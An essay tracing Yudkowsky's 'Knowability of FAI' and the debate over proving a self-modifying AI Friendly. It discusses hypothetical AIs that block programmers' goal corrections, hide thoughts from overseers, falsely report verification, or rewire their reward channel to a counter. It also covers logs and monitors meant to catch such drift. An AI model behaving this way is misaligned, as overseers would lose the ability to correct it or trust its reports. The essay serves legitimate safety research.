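# "Knowability of FAI": Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on proving an AI Friendly before it is built

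## From Creating Friendly AI to the demand for proof, 2001–2004

"Knowability of FAI" is an unfinished essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky put on the SL4 Wiki in the mid-2000s. FAI stands for Friendly AI, his name for a very capable AI whose goals and choices are good for humanity. The essay is about a self-modifying AI, one that can rewrite its own code, including the code that holds its goals. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could know, before building such an AI, that it will be Friendly and stay Friendly through every rewrite, and what a proof of this would establish.

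Much of the early discussion of Friendly AI took place on SL4, a mailing list and wiki that Yudkowsky founded. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, dates his co-founding of the institute to 2001, though other accounts give 2000. According to Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, the original purpose was to bring about a self-improving "seed" AI as soon as possible, not to make AI safe. Some 150,000 people die every day, and he expected such an AI to put an end to that. He first thought the job would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years, but open-source software persuaded him that a small organisation could make a start, which led to the institute.

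### Assurance without proof

By June 2001 his priorities had shifted. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length design document, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers AIs far beyond that threshold, so no safeguard may depend on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, since it will outgrow both conditions.

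Near the start of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky imagines perfect software. Its designers can definitely know that it is perfectly reliable, and can explain why to people who do not program. This is close to the kind of knowledge discussed in "Knowability of FAI", but in 2001 he treats it as a daydream and sets it aside a few pages later. He then aims to engineer an AI that notices and repairs its builders' mistakes.

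He had a real precedent for the danger in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented new rules of thumb for its own use and scored them by their results. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture turned up. Lenat responded by adding a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not alter. Yudkowsky thought that protecting an AI's goals in this way would probably work in its early stages but would fail later, because a mature self-modifying AI would treat an unexplained restriction as a flaw in its design.

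Yudkowsky's example of a feature that lasts is a fast sorting algorithm. If someone replaced it with a slow one and deleted even the AI's memory of the fast one, the AI would eventually reinvent the fast one, because speed helps with whatever the AI is doing. Safeguards had to last in the same way, so the AI would have to want them enough to rebuild them. The whole design therefore rests on a core wish to be Friendly, as Yudkowsky conceded: "If the AI doesn't want to be Friendly, you've already lost."

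One component, *external reference semantics*, was meant to make the AI accept corrections to its goals. Suppose an AI instead treats its three top-level goals, or supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, as correct by definition. The programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three of its present goals if it blocks the change, but only two if it allows it. It therefore blocks the change, without any hostility.

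Subgoals do not cause this trouble. If the AI pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, evidence against that link removes its reason to pursue S1, and the AI can see in advance that it should drop S1 if such evidence arrives. Yudkowsky proposed treating supergoals the same way, as hypotheses about something outside the AI, namely what Friendliness really is. A programmer's correction then counts as evidence about Friendliness, and an AI that resisted it would be discarding information it has reason to want.

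The argument depends on a reliable connection between the evidence and the truth. Disconfirming evidence about S1 tends to turn up when S1 really is a bad idea. The programmers' statements need the same kind of connection to Friendliness, and assigning a probability to each supergoal does not provide it. Yudkowsky warned that probabilistic supergoals are not safe by themselves, because events that can raise or lower the probabilities may become the AI's real goals. In one of his invented dialogues, a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, it decides that its true aim must be his satisfaction with its goal system, and offers to rewire his brain. Yudkowsky added further layers of structure to prevent this. They might well make the failure less likely, but he offered no way to establish beforehand that the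 connection was right.

*Unity of will* was the plan for getting the AI to cooperate with safeguards. Yudkowsky expected that an AI without evolved self-interest could think about itself in the third person. It would recommend precautions for another new and untested AI, so it should recommend the same ones when looking at its own source code. His example is a rule against hiding thoughts from the programmers. Suppose the next version of the AI concludes that it ought to hide something. Either its Friendliness has failed or the programmers are about to make a terrible mistake, and its reasoning could seem the same to it in both cases. A failure in the AI is more likely and would be more disastrous, so the present AI should help build a safeguard that the next version cannot defeat.

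All of this assumes that the AI is Friendly when it consents. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that has already drifted probably will not care about the rule. His fallback was a human-readable log of the AI's thoughts, kept on storage that the AI cannot alter. The log works only if an intention to deceive is visible at the level the log records, a human can recognise that intention, and the entry comes before the deception. He also considered a complete "flight recorder" from which engineers could reconstruct any past state of the AI. Fully verifying the record would mean replaying it, which would take as much computing power as the AI had used since its creation. This could show that nothing had gone wrong so far, but not that nothing would go wrong later. Yudkowsky thought the recorder would reduce anxiety far more than risk.

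The *wisdom tournament* comes closest to the later question, because it was meant to give confidence that an AI would handle surprises. Builders test for the problems they foresee, and an AI that passes may still fail when it meets what Yudkowsky called a philosophy-breaker, an event that invalidates a whole system of beliefs, including the most basic ones. In a tournament, the AI works out how it would have behaved with less knowledge or damaged reasoning, for example if it had been given false facts and an instinct to kill. If the imagined version fails, the AI looks for a general heuristic that would have prevented the failure without requiring more advance knowledge of the answer than a human had when solving the same problem. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that everyone agreed was more likely to survive a philosophy-breaker than he or any other human candidate was.

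That is a comparative standard, and even the test for it was dangerous. He wrote that running an altered copy of the AI "seems vastly unsafe", because a hostile AI inside a software sandbox is still hostile, with only one small barrier to contain it. His best idea was a "shadowself" whose every thought the real AI would watch and could halt. One layer of safeguards would handle trouble twice as bad as expected, and another would handle trouble ten times as bad. If the weaker layer failed even once, that would be a signal to give up on tournaments, perhaps permanently. He was unsure how to solve the problem and reserved tournaments in Friendliness for mature AIs, so the builders would have to trust the AI the whole time it was maturing, before they could run the test.

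### The break of late 2002

For some years Yudkowsky did not think anything stronger was available. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that his younger self used to complain, "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!" He quotes the line as an error, but *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) omits that context, credits the line to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky" and uses it as one of the epigraphs to an argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky separates two uses of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the weaker "I can't see any way to do that", and places all his own earlier uses under the second. The distinction removes a bad reason for giving up but gives no reason to think that a proof exists. In 2008 he was still calling Friendly AI impossible in the weaker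 sense, as a warning to people with easy fixes.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributes his change of mind to a science fiction story he never finished. He had been treating natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. The story involved a third thing, a mindless physical effect that forced a given outcome by constraining whatever led up to it. He generalised from the three cases to the *optimization process*, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible. He had thought of a goal as something a mind holds and might wisely reconsider. The kind of optimization process he now pictured has a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes, and it steers towards whatever scores highest, whether the utility function is good or bad.

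In 2001 he had thought Friendliness should be built in "just to be sure", since he did not know whether a superintelligence could turn the reachable universe into paperclips. He now thought it could, and concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, converting everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this realisation to late 2002. He was writing six years later, and he warns elsewhere that he is unsure of the order of these events and even of the years. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and tolerating some risk of a fundamental mistake, but he now saw that the quality of his arguments did not affect whether the design would kill everyone. Ignorance did not excuse the gamble either, because someone who does not know the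 rules cannot estimate the penalty for breaking them. He concluded that only one policy would have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

This standard is much stricter than the one from 2001. A design that usually recovers from its builders' errors does not meet it, and neither does an AI that is wiser than any human candidate. But the rule doesn't specify what counts as knowing, so one could accept it and still hope to satisfy it with something less rigorous than mathematics. Yudkowsky went further. In *On Doing the Impossible* he writes that he would probably have burst into flames if he had seen at the start that the real problem was to produce "a provably correct Friendly AI".

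Those are later memories, but a message from May 2003 shows how far Yudkowsky had got at the time. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had complained that the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. He added that *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness in a way that only an already superintelligent AI could work out. The second complaint is the more serious one for anyone who wants to know in advance whether an AI will be Friendly, since nobody can check a design against a property that only the finished machine can identify.

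In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) largely conceded the criticism. He called the 2001 theory "confessedly incomplete" and said that a working one would have to reduce entirely to things that physically exist, sensory information available to the AI, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he did not yet have the full specification. He did not demand a proof in this message, but a proof would require that kind of exact statement of what the system is supposed to do.

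In the same message, Yudkowsky said that he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He also rejected the assumption that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard wanted regulators to protect the public, but on Yudkowsky's view, at least as of 2003, the people who could be assured that a design was safe would mainly be those who least needed a regulator.

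### Keeping a goal and choosing one

In June 2004 Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, announced on the Foresight Institute's website that he had posted a new essay, "Collective Volition", on the SL4 Wiki. He described it as a non-technical essay about what a Friendly AI is supposed to do. Better known by its later title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, preferred the newer theory to the guidelines and accepted that it no longer relied on undefined terms, but he still thought that it discounted politics before the arrival of superintelligence.

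Yudkowsky opens the essay by playing down its own subject. Friendly AI, he writes, requires solutions to three problems:

- maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system";
- choosing something nice to do with the AI;
- designing a framework for an invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

An invariant is a property of a system that stays true through every change the system makes to itself. Here it is the target of the AI's optimization, which has to be the same after the thousandth rewrite as before the first. Extrapolated volition is an answer to the problem of choice. Yudkowsky considered the framework the hard part, and his examples show why it differs from choice. In both, the designers chose something pleasant but wrote down something else. An AI whose invariant is a reward button, which someone presses when the AI pleases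 its users, may fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of total reward. One trained to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky called keeping the invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", though MIRI's papers of the following decade make that judgement look optimistic. He did insist on strictness, and listed probabilistic self-modification with no fixed target, such as directed evolution, among the ways to destroy humanity. Small risks add up when an AI rewrites itself often enough. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) speaks of a guarantee that survives a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive all of them only about 37 per cent of the time.

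External reference semantics was meant to allow a mistaken goal to be corrected. In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to reconcile this with a fixed target by putting the constancy at a more abstract level. The process that extrapolates human wishes may rewrite or even replace itself if those wishes favour doing so, and a young AI that finds them too chaotic to extrapolate must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. But the abstract target still has to be the right one. His list of ways to destroy humanity also includes building an AI that improves itself by deduction, with a probability of about 100 per cent of preserving its invariant at each step, without understanding what that invariant would actually do.

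## What the essay says can be proved, about 2005

"Knowability of FAI" dates from about 2005, and its account of proof survives in two paragraphs that a reader later quoted in an online discussion. The rest of this section draws on related texts, mostly messages to the SL4 list from the same year. In one of them, from January, Yudkowsky set out a programme for defining Friendliness mathematically. The messages share the essay's line of thought, but the essay may not make every claim found in them.

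### A theorem about trying

Yudkowsky proposes proving that if the transistors in a chip behave the way they are supposed to, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". The proof would be about how the AI searches for actions, and would not guarantee that those actions succeed. In his illustration, the AI will always seek, to the best of its knowledge, to get little old ladies across the street and to avoid the deaths of nuns.

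"Trying" is too vague for a theorem. Yudkowsky would have the programmers replace it with the complete, exact criterion by which the AI chooses: how it learns a model of reality from experience, how it identifies what in that model matters to its goals, and how it then decides between actions. All of this happens inside the chip, so a proof can cover it without covering the world outside.

The optimization process that Yudkowsky had pictured since 2002 gives a simple version. Let M be the model the AI has learned, and let V be a rule that scores the situations M describes. For each action *a* that it considers, the AI uses M to estimate the probability of each outcome *s*, and it takes the action with the highest value of

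Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*.

The theorem would then be that the chip always produces the action this rule selects, before and after every rewrite, with M always learned by the specified method and V always the specified rule. Every term refers to something the chip stores or computes, so the formula does not include what actually happens after the action.

Yudkowsky was clear that such a proof falls short of certainty about the real world. Cosmic rays could strike all the transistors at exactly the wrong moment and overwrite the program with an evil AI. Descartes's deceiving demon could have fooled the programmers into seeing a computer where there is really a hydrogen bomb. If our world is a simulation, whoever runs it could replace the AI with H. P. Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu. Only the cosmic rays are an engineering problem, because they break the theorem's assumption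 about hardware and engineers can estimate how often that happens. No measurement would help against the demon, who could fake the measurement too, but that is a problem for all knowledge of the physical world, not just for proofs about AI.

The reader who quoted these paragraphs was answering a critic who thought it wrong-headed to expect proofs of much interest about how superintelligent machines will affect humanity in the long run. The critic said this would be "planet-scale social science", and that people are bad at proving things even about complex computer programs. The reader replied that the idea is to prove properties of actions, not of consequences.

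This deals fairly well with the complaint about social science. The AI makes its own forecasts, using whatever evidence it has at the time, so the programmers do not have to forecast politics or the economy for the next thousand years. The theorem governs only how the AI uses those forecasts. If the AI predicts better than its programmers, it could handle questions that they could not have settled in advance.

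But good results still depend on things the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the AI sees an old lady at the kerb. If V counts a shop-window dummy as an old lady, the AI may carry dummies across the street. If M is wrong, the AI may believe the road is empty when a lorry is coming. Even if M and V are both right, the AI may consider too few actions and overlook the footbridge. In each case the AI has tried to be Friendly in the defined sense, and the theorem is still true.

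I think a wrong definition is the worst of these. An AI trying to be Friendly has a reason to improve its model and its search, because better forecasts and better plans serve its goal, though it may do terrible damage before it improves them. It has no comparable reason to repair V, because it uses V to judge any proposed repair. So the move from consequences to actions spares the programmers a great deal of forecasting, but it makes them depend heavily on having written the right definition.

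The distinction does not answer the critic's other objection, about complex programs. The programmers would still have to prove something about learning, valuing and choosing in a program that rewrites itself.

One might also doubt that anyone can prove in advance what an intelligent agent will choose. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a reader posting as "Unknown" argued that an AI that has not yet decided whether to turn the universe into paperclips does not know what it will do, and that if a superintelligence does not know, its programmers cannot know either. Others replied that programmers can know something about a program's output without knowing exactly what it will be. For example, they can know that a chess program will make only legal moves. Yudkowsky answered that a proof that the AI will not do something has to show the AI why doing it would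 be terrible, so the AI accepts the proof and makes its decision at about the same time. If the AI might still take the action should circumstances change, no such proof is available.

On this account, proving that an AI tries to be Friendly rules out few actions absolutely, so guaranteeing that it will never do certain things would require a different theorem. Another commenter noted that a Friendly AI could kill people in the unlikely event that this was the right thing to do.

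### Assurance and invariants

*Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, January 2005) describes the assurance he wanted in terms of probability. It builds on his earlier essay "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", which calls a model technical if it concentrates its probability on a tiny part of the space of possible outcomes. Such a model can still be confidently wrong, so it must also be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90 per cent probability happen about nine times in ten, and evidence must have confirmed it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might give a new AI a 60 per cent chance of being Friendly, but that would not reassure anyone. Yudkowsky wanted an accurate model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes.

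As in the essay, the assurance rests on the assumption that chips behave as their designer said they would. But here Yudkowsky adds that the builders should assign some probability to errors in the transistors and in the chip's specification, test for them, and make sure that a single flipped bit cannot destroy the system. His precedent was *Nanosystems*, in which K. Eric Drexler designs a mechanical logic unit out of carbon atoms whose behaviour is only probabilistic, and calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.

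Redundancy is one way to get such low failure rates. If three circuits each fail one time in a million and the majority decides, a wrong result requires at least two failures at once, which happens about three times in a trillion. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it doesn't hold if a single event, like the burst of cosmic rays in the essay, can hit all three circuits.

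This may not be the same assurance as the one in the essay, because putting nearly all the probability on Friendly *outcomes* sounds like more than proving that the AI will always try. The two fit together well if the outcomes are the versions of itself that the AI might turn into. If they are states of the world, the assurance again requires planet-scale forecasting, which must now also be calibrated. Yudkowsky refers to a model of the AI and to its "continued Friendliness", which favours the first reading, but he does not say explicitly which he means.

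Yudkowsky would get the assurance by encoding the model explicitly and asking the AI to verify its own code. But some version of the AI would have to be running before anyone knew it was Friendly, and a hostile one could falsely report success. A written proof would help, because a small separate program could check every step, and nobody would have to trust the AI that produced it. He does not describe such an arrangement.

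He then defines Friendliness, in the technical sense, as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". A recursively self-improving optimizer is an AI that uses each improvement to find the next. The obvious way to prove such an invariant is by induction. If the first version has the property, and any version with the property builds only successors that have it too, then every version has it.

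This definition doesn't mention human beings or what is good for them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it left open two items on his list from 2004, the choice of invariant and the framework for it. He acknowledged that it also left open how to write an invariant that means what its author thinks it means. He used AIXI to show what could go wrong.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It receives observations and rewards from its environment and considers every computer program that might be generating them. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that someone has found a version that can run on physical hardware, improves itself, and stably keeps the invariant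 "maximize reward channel". Its programmers have attached a big green button to the machine, and by "reward channel" they mean the signal from that button.

Suppose the formal definition of "reward channel" picks out whichever memory location the AI reads its reward from. At first that location is connected to the button. Then the AI rewrites itself to read from an internal counter, which it can increment without limit. The counter now fits the definition. Both the old version and the new one maximise whatever fits the definition, so the invariant has held throughout. The proof contains no mistake, but in Yudkowsky's words, "you would have proved something unhelpful".

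Tying the definition firmly to the button would still end badly, even if everything worked exactly as Hutter specified. AIXI would rearrange everything it could ever affect to maximise the probability of keeping the reward channel at its maximum, and it would give no weight to human lives. The programmers failed to write down what they meant with the counter, while what they meant and wrote down with the button was disastrous to maximise. The invariant could hold in either machine as well as in a Friendly one, so proving that it holds does not show that a machine is Friendly.

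### Checking the invariant against its authors

Yudkowsky blamed the first kind of failure on the connection between what people intend and what they design, which he called "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable". A programmer has a pleasant picture in mind, types something, and hopes that the two match. He wanted the AI to check that match. The theory would describe the programmers' fallible intelligence as part of the causal process that produced the AI, and the AI would verify the invariant against the programmers as well as its code against the invariant. It would examine everything that led to its creation and report anything a human would call a mistake. In the AIXI case, it should notice that the people who wrote "reward channel" were thinking of a button.

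This revives Yudkowsky's 2001 hope for an AI that would find and repair its builders' errors, and with it Hibbard's complaint that "mistaken" had no rigorous definition. The programmers would have to specify what counts as a mistake, or as a human intention, and they could get that wrong. Yudkowsky saw the problem and wanted to apply the framework to itself, to confirm that the verifier does what humans intended a verifier to do. I doubt that this is enough on its own, because a framework that is wrong about human intentions may also be wrong about the intentions behind the framework. He did not present it as a solution, and said he was still trying to figure it out.

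Yudkowsky also expected much less certainty that the invariant matches what the programmers intended than that the hardware will work, and suggested a figure of perhaps 90 per cent. Confidence that the AI will do what they intended is then about 90 per cent at best, even if every proof about the code is flawless, and it makes almost no difference whether the chip fails with probability 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁴.

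Yudkowsky ended the message by dividing Friendly AI into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which it is possible to prove that a recursively self-improving optimizer stays within the invariant.
2. Given an invariant, design an optimizer that proves that it follows it.
3. Devise a framework and a formal protocol for translating a human intention, such as carrying out the collective volition of humankind, into an invariant.
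4. "Intend something good."

In 2004 he had treated keeping an invariant as a single and fairly easy problem. It now takes up the first two items, and the optimizer's proof may itself be conditional, for example on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. (MIRI's later work on Löb's theorem concerns this step.)

Yudkowsky pointed out that the translation problem also limits the choice of invariants, because the permitted class has to be able to represent whatever the protocol produces. Maximising the number in a register is easy to define exactly, but nobody wants an AI that does only that. The collective volition of humankind is closer to what people might want, but in 2005 nobody could state it in a form that allowed a proof. Progress on the first two problems using simple invariants might therefore help little with the third.

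### Whether a working AI could allow such a proof

Several people on SL4 doubted that any of this could apply to an AI that actually worked. In September 2005 Richard Loosemore (2005) argued in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* that an absolute guarantee of Friendliness was impossible. He pointed to systems of many simple parts that interact and adapt. Some of these behave as a whole in regular ways that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Stable and moving patterns appear in it, and he thought that no set of equations would ever derive all of them from the rules.

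Loosemore thought AI designers ignored this. He said they observe that intelligent behaviour looks roughly like Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, and build that reasoning into the system's basic mechanisms. Such a system might run well for a while, then gradually seize up as it learned from a real environment. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a pattern made for a flat one, which seems to fit if one looks only at a small area. He concluded that if working AIs are complex systems in this sense, looking for absolute guarantees is a waste of time, though he left room for "other indications of Friendliness".

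Loosemore's conclusion is slightly stronger than the Game of Life supports. It may be impossible to list all the game's patterns, but it is easy to prove that no influence spreads faster than one cell per step, whatever the starting position. A system can therefore be unpredictable in most respects and still have provable invariants. But this speed limit follows directly from the rule for a single cell, whereas an AI's goal may depend on how its whole learned model of the world fits together. Loosemore's worry is more convincing in that case.

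He was replying to a message in which Yudkowsky said he had given up blind exploration for the sake of Friendly AI: "I understand exactly what I'm doing *before* I do it." This explains why Yudkowsky wanted a proof, but it does not answer the claim that no proof is possible.

Michael Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, gave a more direct answer two weeks later. Wilson was looking for practical AI designs that would permit strong verification. He wrote that the Singularity Institute needed to predict only that the targets of the AI's optimization would not drift out of a certain region. The AI's particular thoughts and actions could be unpredictable, and he agreed that the task would be impossible if one had to predict much more than the targets. This is close to the essay's theorem, which constrains how the AI chooses without specifying what it will choose.

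Wilson thought verification was probably possible for an AI with unlimited computing power. He said that the critical question was whether any design that could run on real computers would meet the requirements, and that neither Yudkowsky nor the institute had done much work on it. Such an AI would have to be Bayesian from the ground up, with components that can interact only in ways that keep the whole system rational. This made it difficult or impossible to use most of the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own structure. He had come to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but he offered this only as a personal opinion and was still working on a demonstration.

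Because it is hard to prove things about complex programs, he proposed building a different sort of program. The risk is that somebody else builds the ordinary sort first. Wilson accepted that enough brute force, neuroscience or luck might produce an AI without any of these constraints, and he expected the result to be hostile to human goals. He was also more willing to compromise than Yudkowsky had been in 2004. If strong verification turned out to be impossible, he would go ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, perhaps after finding ways to increase human intelligence.

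Wilson separated the *structure* of Friendliness (how to verify that an AI will keep to some goal) from its *content* (which goal it should have). He supported Yudkowsky's work on structure but was quite sceptical of his ideas about content. This separation is reasonable up to a point, although he conceded that some of what people would want from a Friendly AI needs additional theory to describe and verify.

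The argument resumed in October, when Loosemore wrote that "Proofs are for mathematicians." He compared asking for a proof about an AI's behaviour to asking for a proof that no tree could ever naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. He preferred experiments in which researchers would build small cognitive systems with different motivations, let them interact in simple virtual worlds, and study how stable and cooperative they were and how they responded to threats. The researchers might also track the systems' thoughts for signs of breakdown.

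Michael Wilson (2005), in *Loosemore's Proposal*, replied that an AI open to formal verification would resemble software more than an organism, so the comparison with trees did not apply. He found the experiments reasonable in outline but "ridiculously unsafe", and thought Loosemore was too optimistic about how far their results would generalise. He thought that designing a stable Friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. He had a point about generalisation, since a small system that behaves well in a virtual world may behave differently once it is much more capable. But an experiment might catch a failure that checking the proof alone would miss, such as an AI switching its reward channel to an internal counter.

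## Restatements, objections and replies, 2006–2012

Yudkowsky published the argument outside the wiki and the mailing list in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. A draft was circulating by June 2006, when Yudkowsky was defending it against Hibbard on SL4.

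Most of Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter is about why people misjudge AI, and proof takes up only a few paragraphs. He discusses it in reply to the claim that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He answers that an AI able to change its goals need not want to, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, he rejects the picture of a selfish AI held back by an added conscience. He argues that the conscience its builders wrote would be the whole AI, so there would be nothing underneath it to rebel.

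That covers deliberate changes, but an AI that tries to preserve its goals might still damage them by accident while rewriting itself. The chapter addresses this risk by discussing computer chips.

### Proofs about chips

A manufacturer cannot patch a chip after selling it, so engineers have good reason to prove a design correct first, even one with 155 million transistors. In Yudkowsky's description, a human engineer chooses the next lemma, an intermediate result in the proof. A complex theorem-proving program then proves it formally, and a simple verifier checks each step.

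In 2006 neither people nor programs could do this alone. An unguided theorem prover has too many possibilities to search, because ten options at each step give 10²⁰ possible twenty-step proofs. Human mathematicians can find such proofs, but they make mistakes, and occasionally someone discovers a flaw in an accepted proof.

Only the verifier has to be trustworthy, since it rejects any invalid step. Yudkowsky adds that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He suggests that an AI might invent large changes to its own code, as a human designer would, and check them as strictly as a verifier does. It might then stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many rewrites.

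He offered this as one possible route and did not develop it. The comparison helps most with what the chapter calls technical failure, where an AI does not work the way its builders think it does. It helps much less with philosophical failure, where they have tried to build the wrong thing, because chip engineers start with an exact definition of multiplication and nobody had such a definition of Friendliness.

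### How errors accumulate

Ordinary testing might show that a rewrite is very likely to be safe. The trouble is the number of rewrites. If each has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive *n* rewrites with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.1 per cent, which would be a good record for most software changes. The goals then have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, *p* would have to be about one in a hundred billion, which is too low for any feasible amount of testing to establish.

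The formula assumes that every rewrite carries the same independent risk, which may be wrong. An AI might get better at checking its work. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved with each rewrite, the total risk would stay below 0.2 per cent however many times the AI rewrote itself. The risk could also grow, because later versions may be more complicated and make bigger changes.

Errors may also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the verifier has a flaw that lets bad rewrites through, and that a sound verifier lets none through. The AI's goals then have at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving, whether it rewrites itself ten times or a billion times. Proof is attractive mainly because it would replace a risk repeated at every rewrite with a single risk, though that risk could still be large.

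In the formula, corruption is also permanent. That is reasonable if nobody outside the AI can intervene, since an AI with corrupted goals has little reason to restore the old ones, but it is too pessimistic if people can notice the change and go back to an earlier version.

### Predicting a smarter mind

Some people doubt that anyone could even begin to prove an AI Friendly, because nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) replies with the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess either player's next move by picking whatever looked best to him. Yet he confidently predicts that the game will end in one of the many possible positions where Kasparov has won.

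The prediction about Kasparov works only for the end of the game, whereas an ordinary shortcut in calculation can also give the intermediate states. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same reasoning gives the answer for minute 37.

In Yudkowsky's other example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend drives him to the airport. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

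The examples show that unpredictable actions can lead to a predictable result. But the theorem in "Knowability of FAI" would supply only the equivalent of knowing what the driver wants. The passenger also relies on experience with friends and drivers, just as confidence in Kasparov comes from his record. A new kind of AI has no such record, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to learn its goals from its design.

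Another difference is that the rules of chess limit what a player can do on the way to winning. A driver who cared only about arriving on time might run over pedestrians, and the prediction that they would arrive on time would still come true. Knowing an AI's target is reassuring only if the target includes everything people care about along the way.

### Rice's theorem

A more technical objection comes from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program multiplies correctly. The same is true of any other property of what a program computes, provided some programs have it and others don't.

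If an algorithm could determine whether any given program multiplies correctly, it could also determine whether any program P stops on any input *x*. It would only need to test a program Q that runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then multiplies two numbers. Q multiplies correctly if P stops, and never reaches the multiplication if P runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program stops, so no algorithm can test every program for correct multiplication either.

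The same reasoning applies to Friendliness. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it meets a given standard of behaviour. He concludes that researchers should be wary of expressing certainty when they discuss the risks of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky's chapter had already raised the theorem and asked how engineers still manage to build chips that multiply. He answers that they "deliberately use designs that they can understand". They can choose a circuit whose structure allows a proof, so they do not have to judge arbitrary ones. Similarly, a civil engineer who wants a bridge to carry 30-tonne lorries needs only one design that demonstrably will, and can add a safety margin without working out the exact load at which the bridge would fail.

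A self-modifying AI could adopt a policy of changing itself only when it has a proof that the change preserves its goals. A verifier can always check a finished proof, so the AI would never need an algorithm that decides whether any given change preserves its goals, which is impossible. It would have to reject some harmless improvements because it could not find proofs for them, and if useful improvements rarely came with proofs, it would fall behind less careful rivals. The AI would face a separate difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, when trying to prove that a successor's reasoning is reliable.

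Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) later gave much the same answer to a paper arguing from computability theory that nobody could contain a superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that people can design programs to be transparent and predictable, so formal verification is not pointless. It also warns that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out a provably Friendly AI, but that does not mean anyone is likely to find one.

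### Legg's impossibility sketch

According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought around 2006 that he had a sketch of a proof that provably Friendly AI was impossible, but the sketch did not hold up. In the comments, a reader posting as "jsevillamol" summarised Legg's argument as the claim that proving an AI both powerful and safe would require proving that it is powerful, which limits of the kind Kurt Gödel discovered rule out.

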